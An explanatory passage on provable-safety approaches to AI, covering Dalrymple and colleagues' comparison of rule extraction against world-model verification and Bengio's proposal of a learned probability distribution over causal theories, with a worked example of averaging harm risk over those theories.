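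Engineers could instead try to extract readable rules from the AI system and prove properties of those rules directly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be harder in many cases. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But the world model can also be the more complex of the two. A thermostat's rule fits on one line, while a model of how heat moves through the building may take thousands. Dalrymple and colleagues leave it as an empirical question which approach is easier in a given field.

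Every version of the method also depends on the specification meaning what people think it means. In Marconato and colleagues' example, the car obeyed a proven rule about pedestrians while its network labelled some pedestrians as red lights. A better model of traffic wouldn't prevent this error, because it occurs when the network maps the camera image to a symbol.

### A learned distribution over theories

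Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a version that doesn't require people to write the world model. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns to estimate $P(T \mid D)$, the probability of each theory $T$ given the data $D$. The theories can be explicit causal models, and the network can sample many of them in proportion to their probability. Ordinary networks are often confidently wrong in new situations, but a distribution over theories can show when several theories fit the data and predict different outcomes.

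The system could then estimate the chance that an action $a$ causes harm by averaging over the theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the action's chance of causing harm under them is 0.1%, 1% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.68%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the least likely theory. If the network left out that theory, the estimate would fall to about 0.18%. A more cautious system could act on the worst plausible theory, but someone would have to decide how improbable a theory must be to be ignored.

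Exact calculation over all theories is usually impossible, so the method relies on approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a larger network or longer training to bring the estimate closer to the true distribution, and more computation while the system runs could also help. They would also favour theories that the system can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them.

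More computation can correct a poor approximation, but if the set of theories leaves out the true one, the system may still become confident in a false one, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. Drawing theories from a very broad language makes this less likely, but it also gives the network far more theories to search, so it can more easily miss a rare, dangerous one.

People would still contribute by choosing that language, setting the starting probabilities and checking the results. At Level 2, they test whether the learned distribution gives enough weight to specific human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. This could reveal, for example, that the network had left out a well-known explanation for an epidemic, but not that it was missing a process no scientist had thought of.
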